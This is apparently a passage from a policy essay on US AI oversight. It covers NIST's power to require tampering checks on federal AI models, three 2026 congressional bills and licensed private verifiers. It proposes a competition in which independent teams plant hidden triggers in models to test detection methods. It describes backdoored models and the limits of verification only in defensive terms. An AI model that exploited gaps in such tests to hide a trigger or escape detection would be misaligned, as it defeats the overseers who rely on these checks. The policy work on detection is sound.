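That is a good result for 18 days' work, but OpenAI decided which versions SecureBio saw and when. In a competition, NIST could require any developer that submits a detection program to let NIST run every finalist's program on one of the developer's recent models, inside the developer's own data center if necessary. An independent team would plant the triggers, so the developer's employees wouldn't know the answers. Some companies would decline to enter, and NIST couldn't force them under present law.

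### What NIST could already require

NIST wouldn't need a new law to make civilian agencies use the winning method. The Secretary of Commerce's binding security standards apply to federal information systems, which legally include an AI model that an agency uses to process information. The law defines security partly as protection against unauthorized modification, such as a hidden trigger, so a FIPS that required agencies to check models for tampering would probably be lawful.

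FIPS 200, issued in 2006, already requires agencies to choose safeguards from a NIST catalog, SP 800-53. NIST could also act more quickly by adding a tampering check to that catalog and its minimum requirements, because the Secretary would not have to approve a new FIPS.

This authority does not extend to frontier AI safety in general. A FIPS limiting how much a model may help with biological weapons would be hard to justify, because the danger is mainly to the public, not to federal computers. No FIPS could stop a company from training or releasing a model. When Congress gave NIST specific duties on AI in 2021, it asked for a voluntary risk framework. A company fighting a mandatory AI standard would surely cite that choice, although it doesn't cancel the older power over federal systems.

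### The bills before Congress

Regulating developers directly would take new legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
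|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to direct standard-setting. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, adds that violations would bring civil penalties. The proposal is the only one of the three with a Republican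 sponsor.

Hashim and colleagues think its biggest problem is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. That delay would at least leave time for a 13-month competition, which could give the government a tested method to cite when the rules took effect. Without a tested method, CAISI would have to base its first binding standards on whatever methods it had.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, from June 2026, would have created research centers to evaluate AI models and organize a hackathon to test them publicly. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times the center's early budget. A hackathon can find flaws, but it lasts days and doesn't require anyone to compare competing methods. The same money could pay for a proper competition.

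### Licensed private regulators

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on private organizations to check developers' work. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious version called a "regulatory market". The government would decide what results it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to choose one and pay for its services. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could change their rules much faster than Congress or NIST.

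Supporters think this suits a technology that is hard to measure. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, which promotes independent verification. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and calls for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. The government is supposed to prevent this by withdrawing licenses from regulators with bad results. That could work for frequent, visible harms such as fraud, but it would come too late for a catastrophe. The market would also be tiny. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, counts roughly five frontier developers. A private regulator that lost one of them by being strict could lose a fifth of the market. The institute suggests that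 government testing could be faster and more independent, but warns that it would be effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

The White House's AI task force has given developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Developers may therefore have to choose private auditors before Congress settles these questions.

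A competition could make either arrangement work better. NIST could use its hidden models as an entrance exam and license only verifiers that found enough of the planted triggers. It could repeat the exam with new models every few months and publish the scores, so a developer that picked a weak verifier would have to explain why. The exam would be equally useful for checking CAISI's own testers. But it would cover only the faults that NIST knows how to plant, so a verifier could pass and still miss a kind of failure that nobody had thought to include.
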